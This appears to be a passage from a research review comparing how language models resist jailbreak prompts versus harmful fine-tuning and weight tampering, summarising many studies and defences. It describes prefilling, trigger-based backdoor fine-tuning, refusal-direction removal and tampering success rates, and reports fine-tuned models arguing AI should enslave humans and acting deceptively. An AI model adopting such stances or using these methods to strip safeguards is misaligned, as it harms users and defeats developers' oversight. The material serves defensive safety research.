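The other remedy in the same study does change the model. The researchers trained Llama 2's chat model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. The harmful part was up to 100 tokens long, and half of the safety examples had none. They also trained the model on ordinary requests to keep it useful. Afterwards, it diverged from the base model much more at later tokens than before. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after this recovery training.

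| Route | Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Harmful beginning of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prompting | Harmful beginning of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Prompting | Automated search for adversarial text | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Prompting | Sampling with many different settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning | Harmful answers | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning | Examples of an assistant that always obeys | 79.5% | 53.9% |
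| Fine-tuning | Harmful answers tied to a secret trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuning | Harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning | Harmless database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |

Recovery training helped against every attack in the table, as we would expect if prompting and fine-tuning exploit the same weakness. But the gains against harmful fine-tuning were modest and depended on the details of the fine-tuning. When the learning rate rose gradually at the start, the trigger attack succeeded more often on the recovery-trained model (83.6%) than on the original (80.5%). Each test used a single amount of fine-tuning, so the results don't show how much longer an attacker would have to train.

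A simple calculation suggests why deeper alignment might help more against prompts than against fine-tuning. Suppose a model gets ten chances to stop during a harmful answer and takes each one with a probability of 0.3. It will finish the answer only 2.8% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power). Prefilling a harmful beginning that skips three of these chances raises this only to 8.2%. Fine-tuning on complete harmful answers, by contrast, trains every position. If it lowers the probability of stopping from 0.3 to 0.02 throughout, the model finishes 82% of harmful answers.

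### Longer bad beginnings and more fine-tuning

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models on responses that began with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text. On one set of requests, 25 tokens reduced refusal rates in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens. A recovery-trained version of Gemma 2 refused 47% to 61% of requests after 500 tokens, depending on the dataset, compared with at most 1.3% for the original. However, recovery training did not help Gemma against one automated attack on the prompt, which succeeded 94% of the time on the recovery-trained model and 92% on the original.

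Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on harmless instructions. After 50 steps, its refusal rate following a 100-token harmful beginning had dropped from 90% to 10%. In the table above, recovery training protected Llama well against harmless fine-tuning, but those tests used plain harmful requests, which a model can refuse from the first token. Zhang and colleagues tested recovery in the middle of an answer. The results may differ because harmless fine-tuning removes the ability to recover before it removes the opening refusal. The models and data also differed, so confirming this would require running both tests on one model.

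The models could still recognize harm when they no longer refused. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a response and applied a simple classifier to the model's activations there. On Gemma, the classifier still detected more than 99% of harmful responses with 100-token beginnings after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, and about 90% after harmful fine-tuning. On Llama 2, it detected nearly all of them even after harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore seems to leave much of the recognition intact but break its link to refusal. The classifier, like the warnings that developers add to prompts, protects a model only while the developer keeps using it.

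### Other ways of extending safety training

Protecting more of the beginning of a response doesn't necessarily protect the rest. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal could make the rest of the response harmful. They compared three kinds of further training for Llama 2's chat model, using 50-token harmful passages.

| Further training | Harmful passage at the beginning | Harmful passage inside a refusal |
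|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from bad beginnings | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery from bad passages at any point | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Each kind of recovery training worked best against the attack it resembled, but it also helped considerably against the other. Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth alone is not a sufficient goal and that models should learn to abandon a harmful course wherever it begins.

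Bach and colleagues looked later in the response for tokens that the base model prefers more strongly than the safety-trained model does. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words rather than harmful content. Making these tokens less likely as Llama 3.1 8B wrote its answers cut the success rate of a four-token prefilling attack from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little effect on most tests of general ability. The method exaggerates differences between the safety-trained model and its base, so it could not have worked if the two had been identical after the opening. Safety training had therefore had some effect on the later tokens, but too little to change the outcome. Applying the same idea during training cut attack success by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models.

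Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, worked on activations instead of output probabilities. Models have a refusal direction, which is strongly active when they refuse and weaker during many jailbreaks. Xie and colleagues randomly removed this direction at different layers and token positions during training, and trained the model to refuse anyway. Attack success rates fell by about 95% across four model families and six attacks. The study did not cover fine-tuning attacks, so its results are not evidence about resistance to fine-tuning.

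Two other methods also produced larger changes at later tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the safety-trained model lowered the log-probability of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 by an average of 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the baseline method. This made a typical unsafe token about 8,000 times less likely, rather than 27 times. The model also resisted prefilling better. Models trained on the structured reasoning in *FalseReject* (2025) still differed greatly from their base models after the first five tokens, but this was measured on requests that only look harmful, so it is weaker evidence about recovery from harmful answers.

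A high divergence at later tokens isn't enough to show that alignment is deep. All positions share the same weights, so training that targets the opening also changes later tokens, in ways that may be unrelated to safety. Young therefore recommends also measuring, at each position, the probability that the model returns to a refusal. Young's proposed objective rewards these recoveries directly by adding a fixed amount to their log odds. If a model has a 1% chance of recovering, adding 4.6 raises the chance to 50%. But when the base model has almost no chance of recovering, as may happen deep inside a harmful answer, the amount needed can become impractically large.

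### Models that reason before answering

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether writing out their thinking before they reply helps reasoning models notice harmful requests. They studied four open models, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A simple classifier predicted whether the model would eventually refuse from the activations at the first token of the reasoning, with scores from 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The first word itself predicted refusal much less accurately, so the information was in the activations and not in the text. It appeared mostly as the model finished reading the prompt.

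The researchers also cut the reasoning off at different points and sampled eight final answers from each. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of answers that refused, so it is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when half refuse. After the first fifth of the reasoning, average disagreement was already below 0.2. About 74% of the apparent reversals in the reasoning text came when the outcome was practically fixed. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

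These results extend the idea of an early decision to newer models, but they change when that decision seems to happen. A fifth of a long chain of reasoning can be far more than a few tokens, and much of the decision seems to come before the first word. If so, protecting particular opening words would not protect the decision. After harmful fine-tuning, Khursheed and colleagues found reasoning that mostly argued that the rules did not apply, but this could also be a justification for a decision the model had already made. Reasoning can still matter for other kinds of misbehaviour. In Kaplan's experiments, harmful fine-tuning damaged the model's answers about seeking resources much less when the model reasoned first.

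Developers can also train a model to assess the user's intent and commit to an explicit decision before it replies, as in *ShallowDefend* (2026). Safety training then changes the whole assessment instead of just the opening of a refusal. But overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, so a short part of the output still strongly influenced the reply's safety.

### How far the argument reaches

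The argument that shallow alignment weakens a model against both prompting and fine-tuning assumes that safety training acts mainly on the opening of a response. Divergence measurements support this for several open models, though newer training methods can spread the change further. The argument also assumes that a model will usually continue as it began. Prefilling shows that this is often true, but researchers have gotten models to recover by training them or by amplifying weak signals.

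This explanation also requires that attacks work by changing the opening of the response. The restrained objective is strong evidence that fine-tuning attacks do, but for prompts it depends on the attack. Prefilling replaces the opening by definition, while a prompt full of bad examples might change the model's idea of the whole task. A model can therefore resist one kind of prompt much better than another. Dai and Patel found that the 20-billion-weight version of OpenAI's gpt-oss largely resisted 128 examples in its prompt, yet Zhang and colleagues could overcome refusals in gpt-oss with a short harmful beginning.

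If all three premises hold, ordinary refusal training should leave a model weak against both prompting and fine-tuning, with only a small gap between its resistance to each. A larger gap should appear when an attack or a defence bypasses the early tokens. Recovery training fits this prediction, because it acts on later tokens and helps most against prefilling. The model with safety reflections in *Beyond Safe Data* followed a similar pattern, keeping its advantage against prompts but not against attacker-controlled harmful fine-tuning. To explain why fine-tuning can overcome the added depth so easily, the account needs a further claim about how training on complete answers changes all positions together.

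The account fits emergent misalignment less well. When someone asks for ways to make money quickly, a safe model has no reason to refuse, so there is no opening refusal for fine-tuning to remove. Betley and colleagues also compared models and found that lost refusals and broad misalignment can occur separately. The experiments with recovery training and restrained fine-tuning measured only answers to harmful requests, so they don't show whether either remedy would prevent emergent misalignment.

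Young's analysis suggests that the important tokens may come later in such cases. An answer about investing can begin with several sensible sentences before it recommends something reckless. The recommendation makes the answer harmful, so training that penalized such answers would apply its signal there rather than to the opening words. Protecting the first five tokens would do little to stop fine-tuning from changing the recommendation.

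## Adversarial training that covers prompts but not weight changes

The remaining explanation is that a model's resistance to prompts and its resistance to weight changes differ because of the attacks its developer chose for adversarial training. This training makes the model harder to misalign in the ways the developer tried, and any protection against other attacks is a by-product.

### Two different worst cases

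Ordinary safety training lowers a model's average loss on a set of requests. Adversarial training lowers its worst loss. The developer searches for prompts that make the model behave badly, trains the model on them and then searches again. Let θ be the model's weights, P the set of prompts that the search covers, and L(θ, p) the loss on prompt p, which is high when the model answers harmfully. The prompt objective is

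min over θ of [max over p in P of L(θ, p)]

If three hostile prompts give losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0, the value in brackets is 2.0, and training concentrates on the third prompt.

The weight objective replaces the set of prompts with a set Δ of possible changes to the weights. For an ordinary harmful request x, it is

min over θ of [max over δ in Δ of L(θ + δ, x)]

The prompt objective measures the loss only at θ, so a model can do well on it and still do badly on the weight objective. The loss can be low at θ for every prompt in P but high at θ + δ, a short distance away, and the high loss there doesn't affect training.

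Resistance to weight changes is more likely to carry over to prompts than the reverse. Dherin and colleagues proved that a prompt acts like a small weight change, so a model that withstood all the changes corresponding to hostile prompts should withstand those prompts too. This is not guaranteed, because the equivalent change differs from token to token and developers can train against only a small sample of weight changes.

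Even among prompts, protection can be specific to the attacks in P. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examined models that score text, such as those that rank search results. Training them against small word substitutions did not reliably help against passages inserted into the text, and training against insertions usually helped less against substitutions.

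### A toy model of refusal

As with the belief-updating equation, the same success against prompts can leave different levels of weight resistance. In a simple model of adversarial training, let the refusal score be

z = b − a·s

where s is the pressure from the prompt, from 0 to 8. The model refuses when z is above 0. The number b is its tendency to refuse without any pressure, and a is its sensitivity to pressure. If b = 4 and a = 1, the model stops refusing when s reaches 4.

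Adversarial training on prompts could fix this by raising b to 10 or lowering a to 0.25. Both give z = 2 at the highest pressure, so the prompt objective can't distinguish between them. Now suppose an attacker uses no prompt pressure but fine-tunes the model to lower b.

| Model | z at s = 8 | Pressure at which refusal fails | Reduction in b that undoes refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: b = 4, a = 1 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
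| Higher tendency to refuse: b = 10, a = 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Lower sensitivity: b = 4, a = 0.25 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

Lowering the sensitivity gives the greatest prompt resistance of the three but adds no weight resistance. Raising the tendency to refuse multiplies both kinds of resistance by 2.5.

If the developer instead trains on the weight objective, requiring the model to keep refusing after b falls by up to 8, lowering a doesn't help and b must rise above 8. The model then also withstands every prompt in the range. This assumes that the attacker changes only b. Fine-tuning the less sensitive model to bring a back to 1 would restore its old weakness to prompts without changing its answers to plain requests.

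### A defence against prompts that fine-tuning quickly breaks

The training method in *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to producing the less sensitive model. The method builds on the finding that models have one internal direction for recognizing harm and another for refusing. Different jailbreaks suppress different directions: asking a model to play an unrestricted character suppressed refusal but left the recognition of harm intact, rewording the request suppressed recognition, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. Chua and colleagues trained models to activate the two directions together, so that a jailbreak would have to suppress both.

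After training, the average success rate of four jailbreaks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen2.5 7B. The models refused harmless requests about as often as before, or less often. Disguising requests as code remained the most effective attack, with a 29.0% success rate on Llama, because the models recognized little of the harm in those requests, so the training had little recognition to strengthen.

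Yet fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples broke the defence. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the defensive training having altered only a small part of the model's activations. This narrow change preserved the model's general abilities but was easier to undo than a broader one.

Chua and colleagues designed HARC only to withstand prompts, though it isn't strictly adversarial training because it doesn't search for hostile prompts during training. The figure of 160 examples shows that a model can gain much more resistance to prompts and still have little resistance to weight changes. HARC may have added some of that little resistance, depending on how many examples the original model would have withstood.

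### Eleven attacks on 65 models

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison of prompts and weight changes on the same models. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B to try to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and added one published model, for a total of 65. They then tested each model against five attacks through its input and six tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or activations.

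The score is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that a model answers correctly, and guessing gives about 0.25. The table shows the best version from several methods.

| Model | Before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
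| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Representation rerouting trains a model to send its activations on dangerous topics in an unrelated direction. This training lowered the score by 0.44, of which the best input attack recovered about 5% and the best tampering attack about 91%. In a test with prompts alone, the knowledge would have seemed almost gone.

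TAR was the exception. It trains a model against short simulated fine-tuning attacks, which is a version of the weight objective, and it held the score to 0.36. But the model's conversation rating fell from 0.78 to 0.12, so the method had damaged the model as a whole. Che and colleagues don't consider this kind of resistance much of an achievement.

These figures suggest two separate kinds of resistance, but the results across all 65 models are less clear-cut. Input attacks tended to extract more knowledge from models that were also more vulnerable to some kinds of tampering, namely attacks on activations, deletion of the least important weights and fine-tuning on harmless text. Che and colleagues also found that three underlying scores for each model, or principal components, accounted for 89% of the variation in results across all 11 attacks.

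Part of this pattern may come from the choice of models. Versions saved early in unlearning still had most of their knowledge, so no attack could restore much, and this alone would make the results of different attacks correlate. Che and colleagues reduced this problem by giving more weight to models that had unlearned successfully. All the models were also made from one original model, using only eight unlearning methods.

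The strongest of the three components also separated the two kinds of harmful fine-tuning from all the other attacks. This division is not exactly one between inputs and weights, because harmless fine-tuning and deleting weights had effects more like those of some input attacks. A weight change made for an unrelated reason may therefore test much the same weakness as a prompt, while training aimed at the forbidden behaviour finds other weaknesses.

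Fine-tuning attacks usually gave testers an upper estimate of how much knowledge prompts could restore. The better of the two harmful fine-tuning attacks restored at least as much knowledge as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also restored at least as much as a separate attack, which the UK AI Security Institute had kept private, on 60 of the models. The study left many-shot prompts out of its five input attacks because they had consistently failed in this setting, so it doesn't show how resistance to bad examples in a prompt relates to resistance to weight changes.

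### The same comparison for refusals

Unlearning is meant to remove a model's ability to answer, whereas most safety training teaches the model to refuse but leaves that ability in place. Che and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison on nine existing variants of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with every request.

Fine-tuning again beat the best of the five input attacks, except on the model that already complied. Three components accounted for 96% of the variation, but a few components can nearly always account for most of the variation among only nine models. Tampering success did not clearly correlate with the success of the five input attacks, but it did correlate with that of Cascade, a stronger attack that spreads its prompts over several turns. Nine models are too few for either result to settle whether prompt resistance and weight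 resistance rise together for refusals.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence on refusals. The researchers tested nine kinds of tampering attack on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights. They tried 40 variations of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10%. Another model rated the answers from 0 to 1, based on how far they complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing they were. Every model scored at least 0.74 under the attack that made its answers most harmful.

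Five of them were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. One used representation rerouting and another used training against perturbed activations. Che and colleagues had described these two methods as the state of the art among open models for resisting jailbreaks, but neither gave lasting protection against tampering. CRL, an extension of rerouting, reached 0.87 under its worst attack, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. It did help against harmless fine-tuning, where it averaged 0.26 and the undefended model averaged 0.35. The published TAR model lowered the worst result by 0.12, but its general-knowledge score was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the original.

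Ordinary post-training had no consistent effect on how well models resisted weight tampering. Post-trained Qwen3 models were usually slightly less harmful after tampering than their base models. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the average harmfulness score across malicious attacks was 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the base model. In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-tuned models were usually more harmful, apparently because they wrote better answers once they complied. The score reflects both willingness to comply and the quality of the answers, so it can understate how much safety training adds to resistance.

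Hossain and colleagues looked for the worst result an attacker could reach, so their figures could miss a delay in reaching it. Such a delay may matter little in practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only a few minutes and cost only tens of dollars. It also reports that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model known to have gone through harmful fine-tuning tests before its release.

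### Training against weight changes

If the gap comes from the choice of attacks, adding weight changes to training should narrow it. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests this with a method called PATCHER. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for several hundred steps and records the total change in its weights, δ. The defence then minimizes

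α·L(θ + δ) + (1 − α)·L(θ)

where L is now the loss on safe answers and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The model has to answer safely both as it is and with the harmful change added. Simulating a long attack for every training step would be too expensive, so PATCHER reuses each δ for up to 1,000 steps before computing a new one.

The main tests used a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

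| Training | Harmful fine-tuning | Automated search for adversarial text | Harmful examples in the prompt | Requests reworded by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 56.0% | 53.5% | 12.0% | 95.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 44.0% | 9.0% | 85.5% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 85.0% | 52.5% | 99.5% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 67.5% | 40.5% | 100% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 15.0% | 1.5% | 53.5% |

PATCHER's training included no hostile prompts, yet it improved resistance to all three kinds. This fits the expectation that protection against weight changes carries over to prompts more readily than the reverse. The other results fit it less well. Vaccine, Booster and TAR also defend against fine-tuning, but Vaccine and TAR did worse than ordinary refusal training against both fine-tuning and prompts. Across these five models, those that resisted fine-tuning better mostly resisted prompts better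 too.

PATCHER's protection also depended on which weight changes its training had covered. The 18.2% rate came from fine-tuning on data similar to the data in the simulated attacks. PATCHER lowered the rate from 70.4% to 37.1% for data from a second collection, but only from 76.1% to 71.4% for data from a third. Training against simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection, but the benefit grew quickly as the developers lengthened the attacks to 300 steps. Ackerman and Panickssery's success with longer training prompts may reflect a similar effect, though on the prompt objective.

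### How far protection against weight changes extends

The set Δ is always limited, and an attacker with the weights doesn't have to stay inside it. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning and finds that each assumes a limited attacker. Some prepare the model for bounded changes to its weights or activations, and others for a short simulated attack. A third group removes useful information from the activations that harmful text produces, and the rest try to make harmful training damage the model's general abilities.

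They then applied six of the defences to four models and fine-tuned the results on harmful answers at three learning rates, measuring each model at 21 points. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. Harmfulness usually rose over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so many of the defences didn't even delay it much.

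The defences didn't fail equally, however, as the smallest increase was only 0.022. One of them, VAA, kept the model Zephyr at or below 0.069 in every run. The defended Zephyr was less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 on general tests compared with 0.664 for the original. Zloczower and colleagues used one run per setting and can't rule out that longer training would have broken this defence too.

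TamperBench reports a similar contrast between weak and strong attacks. After the researchers tuned Booster against a deliberately weakened fine-tuning attack, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness under that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, every defended model they tuned this way still reached a harmfulness of at least 0.82.

A defence can also cover one kind of weight change and miss another. Besides fine-tuning a model, an attacker can edit its weights to remove its refusal direction, which requires no harmful training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces ART, which trains a model against simulated edits of this kind, and compares it with existing defences on Llama 3.1 8B.

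| Defence | Success of harmful fine-tuning | Success of removing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART helped against the edit it had simulated but made no difference against fine-tuning. TAR, which simulates fine-tuning, helped more against fine-tuning but also gave some protection against the edit. Combining them kept most of the benefit of each. We would expect this pattern if coverage determines resistance, but it also means that "weight resistance" isn't a single quantity.

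Kuo and colleagues argue that these defences share a deeper weakness, because they suppress answers that the model still has the knowledge to give. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, accepts that attackers will remove refusals and instead trains models to give fluent but wrong answers once someone has tampered with them. After tampering, 51% to 90% of answers to hazardous requests across eight models contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same attacks. Repeated sampling could still sometimes recover a usable answer. Before tampering, the defended models kept most of their refusal behaviour, so the method mainly adds protection against weight changes, if misbehaviour is defined as giving usable information rather than merely complying.

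### Perturbed activations as a middle case

Between prompts and weights lie activations, which both of them affect. In latent adversarial training, the developer adds a disturbance e to the model's activations h, chosen to cause as much harm as possible within a size limit r, and trains the model to behave well anyway:

min over θ of [max over e with |e| ≤ r of L(θ, h + e)]

Developers often train models against disturbances to their activations because searching for a bad disturbance is much faster than searching for a bad prompt. This training could also protect against some weight changes. Changing a layer's weights by ΔW shifts its output by ΔW·h, where h is the layer's input, and training has already prepared the model for this shift if it is no larger than r, the size limit on disturbances during training. But fine-tuning usually changes many layers at once. If r = 1 and ten layers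 each push the activations by 0.5 in the same direction, the total can reach 5, which is five times that limit.

The effect also depends on where in the network the disturbance enters. In the toy model, a disturbance to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, acts like extra pressure, so the score is b − a(s + e). Training can make the model resist a disturbance of 8 by lowering a to 0.25, which doesn't make it more resistant to weight changes. If the disturbance enters after the model has processed the prompt, the score is b − as − e. Lowering a doesn't reduce e, so training has to raise b.

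*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses simplified transformers that learn linear regression from examples, and proves a limit on how much damage adversarial text at the end of a prompt can do. The limit is tighter when training disturbs the embeddings more, which helps explain why this kind of training protects against real prompts. The theorem doesn't cover changes to the weights.

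Latent adversarial training seems to help more against prompts than against fine-tuning. In the PATCHER experiments, it cut the success rate of reworded requests from 95.5% to 55.0%, almost as much as PATCHER did, but it cut the success rate of automated searches only from 53.5% to 47.0%. When Che and colleagues added it to the unlearning method RMU, the best tampering attack raised the hazardous-knowledge score by 0.32, compared with 0.31 without it. Their comparison of attacks also suggests this difference, because attacks on activations resembled input attacks more closely than the two kinds of harmful fine-tuning resembled each other.

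*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports broader protection from a related approach. The approach uses probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to train the model away from harmful internal states. Harmfulness stayed low under automated prompt searches and prefilling, and removing refusal directions from the weights had little effect. But none of the prompt attacks was adapted to the defence, and removing a refusal direction changes the weights much more narrowly than harmful fine-tuning does.

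### Why some weight changes matter more than others

The coverage account explains why training against prompts often leaves a model easy to fine-tune, and why ART and TAR protect against different changes. It is less useful for predicting how far protection will spread beyond the attacks used in training. Whether weight resistance rises with prompt resistance depends on whether training raises b or lowers a, and the prompt objective doesn't determine which happens. The correlations among the 65 models also require a shared cause, which a list of attacks doesn't provide.

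Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Anchor* that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to whether it makes a model harmful. This is a problem for one natural definition of Δ, as all weight changes up to a certain distance. They fine-tuned a model on harmful examples while keeping its weights close to the original. Between step 60 and step 600, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance from the original weights barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88. Training on harmless tasks moved the weights further, by more than 2, without making the model harmful.

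The direction of the change must be what matters, but there are too many harmful directions for a developer to list and block. When Lu and colleagues confined fine-tuning to a narrow, randomly chosen part of the possible weight changes, it still restored harmful answers in every trial. This suggests that a great many different weight changes can produce the same behaviour. It doesn't show that all directions are equally dangerous, because each trial left many numbers free to adjust. Nadaf's attempt to keep weight updates away from persona directions failed in a similar way.

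Lu and colleagues responded with a method that constrains a model's activations rather than its weight changes. While a provider fine-tunes the model on a customer's data, the method keeps its final activations on a few harmful requests close to their original values. Harmful answers averaged 5.7%, compared with 70.7% under ordinary fine-tuning. The method does not address hostile prompts and, like restrained fine-tuning, works only while the provider controls the training. To protect a model that others can train freely, a developer would have to know in advance which weight changes lead to harmful behaviour, and the coverage account provides no way to identify them.

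## Studies that give a model the same examples in a prompt and in training

Most of the experiments so far used different material for prompts and for fine-tuning, so a model may have seemed to resist one better only because the material used for it was weaker. A few researchers have given a model the same examples, or the same kind of examples, in prompts and in fine-tuning. They didn't compare models before and after safety training, so they didn't measure a resistance gap, but their results show how much the effects of prompting and fine-tuning differ to begin with.

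Ghosh and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning by teaching models invented languages. They argue that a fair comparison needs the same well-defined task for both methods, the same examples, and a score that means the same thing for both. They also let each method use its best settings. Under these conditions, fine-tuning usually did better on new strings from the language the model had learned, while the two methods did about equally well on altered versions of that language.

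Comparisons more relevant to misbehaviour only partly meet these conditions. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used insecure code. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) used invented facts, and *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues) used harmless facts about a historical figure.

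| | Model | In the prompt | In training | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o | Up to 256 examples | About 6,000 examples | Unrelated to code |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | The whole dataset, or an eighth of the largest ones | The whole dataset | The same for both |
| Berczi and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 in the prompt tests, GPT-4.1 in training | Up to 32 facts | 90 facts, up to five times each | The same for both |

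### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. On unrelated questions, the model then argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively. Up to 256 examples of such code in the prompt had no comparable effect. Examples of bad advice in the prompt later misaligned other models, so this null result doesn't hold for in-context learning in general, but it may hold for insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Afonin and colleagues at first found misalignment with medical and security examples in the prompt but none with insecure code.

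Training used more than 20 times as many examples as the longest prompt. In a conference presentation, Betley and colleagues reported that misalignment increased with the size of the dataset, so 256 examples might have had little effect in training either. Going through the data more than once did not increase misalignment. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, repeating the examples in a prompt made the results worse.

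It also matters how often the prompted model wrote insecure code itself. If it rarely did, the examples had barely taught it the narrow behaviour, so it had little to generalize to other subjects. If it usually did, the prompt had taught the behaviour without the broader misalignment, and prompting and fine-tuning would differ in how they generalize as well as in how strongly they affect the model.

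The format of the test questions can change the result too. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on insecure code and tested it with two chat formats. It gave misaligned answers 58.2% of the time when the format labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant, but 5.6% when it labelled them as two users. After training on secure code, the figures were 2.6% and 1.6%. A prompt full of examples changes what surrounds the test question, so no comparison of prompting and fine-tuning can keep the format exactly the same. The choice of questions also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original study found 20% misalignment on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

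### Learning a fact in one direction

Lampinen and colleagues used facts that the model could not have seen before. One of their tests used 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities, written for an earlier study. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by a description of her as the director of a certain film. For others, the order varied between examples. The researchers then gave the model a description of someone from the first group and compared the probabilities it assigned to the right name and three wrong ones.

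With the dataset in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash was almost always right. After fine-tuning on the same data, it was almost always wrong, scoring below the 25% expected from guessing. It consistently preferred names that it had learned to produce as answers during training, so its low score reflects that preference as well as a failure to reverse the facts. The weights could store the reversed facts, however. Fine-tuning did about as well as prompting when the training data also included conclusions that a model had drawn from the dataset in context.

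This result counts against the idea that examples in a prompt have the same effect as fine-tuning on them. It doesn't conflict with the exact equivalence between a prompt and a rank-1 weight change, because that weight change needn't resemble the one that training makes.

Prompting did not always generalize better. When the facts formed a connected system of 110 invented categories, fine-tuned models got some reversals right, and prompting had a smaller advantage. For categories that appeared in only one fact, prompting barely helped. A smaller Gemini model did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some questions that required combining two facts. On an invented mathematical procedure, prompting did better with few examples but improved little with more, whereas fine-tuning kept improving.

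Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, found the opposite pattern. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". The model could then identify the place as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, although no training example stated any of this. When GPT-3.5 instead saw up to 200 statements of the same kind in its prompt, and could not reason in writing, it did worse than after fine-tuning on all five tasks and essentially failed on three. Going from 10 to 200 examples made little difference. However, the researchers had chosen the tasks to demonstrate what fine-tuning can do, some training sets had thousands of examples, and GPT-4 did better with prompts in early tests.

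These two studies may disagree because their tasks differ. A model has to find and use one statement in its prompt to reverse a fact about a celebrity, but it has to combine many weak clues to identify Paris. Emergent misalignment seems closer to the second task, since no single piece of insecure code shows that the assistant is malicious. This could help explain why insecure code in the prompt had no broad effect.

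The comparison is limited because factual questions test what a model can work out, while misbehaviour also depends on which of several possible answers it tends to give. A safety-trained model may understand what the examples suggest and still not act on it. The factual studies show that neither prompting nor fine-tuning always generalizes more widely, but they don't show which one will misalign a model more easily.

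### Harmless facts that point to a person

Berczi and colleagues directly tested whether examples can change a model's character. They gave models questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favourite music, without naming him or mentioning his politics. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning on such facts could make a model adopt his persona when asked about unrelated subjects.

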